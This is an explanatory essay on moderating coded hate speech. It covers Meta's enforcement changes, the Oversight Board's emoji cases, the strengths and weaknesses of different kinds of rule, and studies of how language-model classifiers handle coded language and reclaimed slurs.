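Meta's change in enforcement may matter more for coded hate than its change in wording. Before January 2025, Meta's software looked for violations and removed them automatically. Removals of hateful posts now depend on reports from users and selected partner organizations, except in some crises and other special cases, according to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). Insiders who enjoy a coded joke and outsiders who don't understand it are both unlikely to report it.

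Meta also told the Board that it now uses large language models as a second check on enforcement decisions, mainly for posts that its systems have already flagged for removal. A check at this stage can prevent the removal of a harmless post, but it cannot find a coded post that the first system missed.

Reports do not guarantee removal either. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film scene in which two men argue over a monkey. The post labelled the men as football clubs and included text about young Brazilian players. In the second case, an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video condemning racism, and another user wrote a comment that used monkey emoji for Black people. Twelve users reported the Facebook post and 62 reported the Instagram comment. Meta's software and human reviewers left both up, and the company removed them only after the Board selected the cases.

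Meta's policy already prohibited comparing Black people to apes "in written or visual form", and its internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible comparison. Rewriting the rule would not have fixed the language problems in these two cases. Meta's software could not confidently identify the Instagram comment as English, and the Brazilian post went to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

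### Lists, definitions and tests of context

A platform can write a rule for coded hate in three ways, and many policies combine them.

| Type of rule | Invented example | Does it cover a new code? | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of terms | Remove any post with a listed word | Only after someone adds it | It also catches harmless uses |
| General definition | Remove attacks on people for their religion, in any words | Yes, if the moderator understands the code | Moderators disagree about what counts |
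| Test of context | Remove posts that mention "Zionists" and claim they control the media | Only if the test covers the term and the accusation | The relevant context may be outside the post |

Lists of banned words are the easiest to apply consistently, but they can do great damage when a word has several meanings. Facebook's past ban on a Burmese slur for Muslims also caught innocent words that contained the slur. Meta had a larger problem with its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", though that rule concerned support for terrorism, not hate speech. The Forward reported that Meta said the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. But Arabic speakers also use it to honour people who died in natural disasters, and the Oversight Board called Meta's approach overbroad.

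Meta later moved to end the ban. JNS reported that the head of an antisemitism watchdog objected, saying that terrorist groups recruit on social media and that companies should prevent this. Checking context can reduce the damage, but moderators then need time to read the post and knowledge of the language and the event it describes.

A general definition still applies when antisemites switch from "Skype" to a juice-box emoji, because the attack on Jews is the same. But moderators can't learn from the definition what the emoji means. In its internal guidance on emoji, Meta lists examples to help reviewers recognize such meanings, but tells them to judge each use by its context.

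### An experiment with fourteen parts of a definition

The wording of a definition can also change how a language model behaves. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and divided them into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected traits, the possible consequences and exceptions for merely offensive speech. They then combined standard wordings of most elements into new definitions and put these in prompts.

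The researchers tested three small open models on 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: HateCheck, DynaHate and Measuring Hate Speech, which is a collection of real social media posts. About 68% of the texts from each dataset were hateful. The researchers ran each experiment three times.

One added element was a statement that hate speech can be implicit and use coded language, irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The table shows macro F1, in percent, before and after the researchers added it to a definition that already listed protected traits.

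| Model | HateCheck | DynaHate | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.9 → 80.7 | 56.1 → 61.0 | 77.9 → 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 → 77.4 | 74.2 → 73.0 | 73.1 → 71.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 75.7 → 75.7 | 63.0 → 63.3 | 75.0 → 74.9 |

The addition helped Mistral, hurt Llama 3 and barely affected Flan-T5. The models' earlier tendencies probably explain much of this. Mistral tended to miss hateful texts, so a reminder that hate can be indirect led it to flag more of them. Llama 3 already flagged too many harmless texts.

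Llama 3 scored 84.8 on HateCheck with no definition and at most 80.1 with one. Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had seen HateCheck during training. Flan-T5 did better with any definition than with none, by at most about four points.

Exceptions in a definition can also help. When the researchers told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech, its errors on harmless but misleading HateCheck sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Sentences that quote hate to condemn it remained the hardest to classify. Even Llama 3, the best model on HateCheck, misclassified 93.75% of them.

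All three models are smaller and older than those a large platform could use today, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. But an operator who adds a sentence about coded language to a policy should test the change on the model that will apply the policy, using both harmless and hateful posts.

A platform that switches to another supplier's moderation system may change what its users can post without editing its published rules. At the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven moderation systems about 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. They built the sentences from interchangeable parts so that they could change the group and keep the rest. The systems often disagreed on identical sentences, and they differed more over groups defined by education, class or personal interests than over those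 defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Many hate speech policies do not protect people for their education or hobbies, so some of the disagreement may reflect different definitions rather than mistakes.

### Models that read the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that apply an operator's own policy. The operator gives the model the policy and a post, and the model produces a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the new models may be too slow and costly to run on every post.

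Google's ShieldGemma works in a similar way but gives no explanation. Given a policy and a post, it estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy. An operator can flag posts with a probability above 0.5.

When a model reads a written policy to judge posts, an operator who learns of a new code can add a sentence to the policy instead of retraining the model, such as "treat the juice-box emoji as a reference to Jews when the post accuses someone of a conspiracy". The change applies from the next post the model reads, and the operator can delete the sentence if it causes too many mistakes.

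Somebody still has to discover the code before the operator can add it to the policy. Suppose moderators need six weeks to notice a code and retraining a classifier takes another four. Editing the policy instead could shorten the delay from ten weeks to about six, but the code would spread unchecked during that time. The operator also has to understand the code well enough to exclude juice advertisements, and has to check that the new sentence in the policy doesn't change decisions about other posts.

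The model also may not follow the sentence as intended. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with reclaimed slurs, which can insult a group or express friendship among its members.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Meta allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear, but it may remove the post if it isn't, so the writer has to make a friendly use obvious to a stranger.

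Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, women and gay men. The collection is called IYKYK but is unrelated to de Kock and colleagues' paper of that name on extremist forums. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

The researchers tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective. Across all three slurs, agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that called every use reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat 59%, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Most systems did best on the slur for women and worst on the slur for Black people.

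WildGuard, a system designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. The results for OpenAI's moderation service are harder to interpret because the audit says the service returns probability scores, but also reports written explanations from it without making clear how they were produced.

The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, while the basic prompt gave the models only the text and the slur. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the models lacking this information rather than misunderstanding the post. Real moderators often don't know whether the author belongs to the group either.

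Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts to see whether a policy could correct the errors. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the policy. Its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it gave to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers conclude that the statement made ShieldGemma more lenient overall without helping it distinguish the two uses. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the statement may have helped a little, but an operator who added it would still miss more real insults.

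With the definitions added, most of the labels that Gemma 2 changed became correct, but most of those that Llama 3 changed became wrong. The models also began to repeat the definitions in their explanations. Words such as "identity" and "camaraderie" became common in explanations of reclaimed uses of all three slurs and replaced details about particular communities. An explanation that quotes the policy can therefore look more careful even if the decision is no better.

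Chance and Chang treat Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as systems whose policy an operator cannot change through the prompt, so they could not test a correction on either one. They argue that platforms should prefer systems with visible, editable policies. Their results only partly support this, since an operator can edit a policy to attempt a correction, but the model may not improve.

### Other people who use coded language

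Many people use coded language to protect themselves or to talk among friends. While sex between men was a crime in Britain, some gay men used a slang called Polari to recognize each other. When Chinese censors blocked the #MeToo hashtag in 2018, women wrote "rice bunny" instead, because the Chinese words sound like "me too". "Rice bunny" looks similar to the "Skype" of Operation Google when software searches for ordinary words in unusual contexts. The software can detect that a word has a second meaning, but not whether the people using it are attacking someone or hiding from a censor.

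Emoji create the same problem. The Oversight Board examined the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on Facebook and on Instagram over a year. Most showed videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In posts about Black people, some users compared Black people to animals, others condemned that comparison, and some who appeared to be Black used the emoji jokingly about themselves, though the Board could not verify their identities. A filter that removed every post about racism containing a monkey emoji would also remove posts by some of the people the policy is meant to protect.

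Wider detection is more dangerous when the operator is hostile. If Facebook misreads a reclaimed slur, the user may lose a post or an account. If police in a country that outlaws homosexuality have a list of current gay slang, they can use it to find people to arrest. Mendelsohn and colleagues warned that authoritarian governments could misuse such tools. Published lists of a persecuted group's codes carry the same risk, because researchers cannot control who uses them.

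Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking, and sending the rest to human reviewers. They also want the affected communities to help write the rules. Their approach would reduce mistakes but could require many reviewers, since harmless uses of a common word usually far outnumber coded ones.

For ambiguous posts, the Oversight Board encourages Meta to explore milder measures, such as a notice that lets the user reconsider. Someone who had used a friendly in-joke could add context or ignore the notice, but someone trying to evade the filter would learn that Meta had recognized the code.
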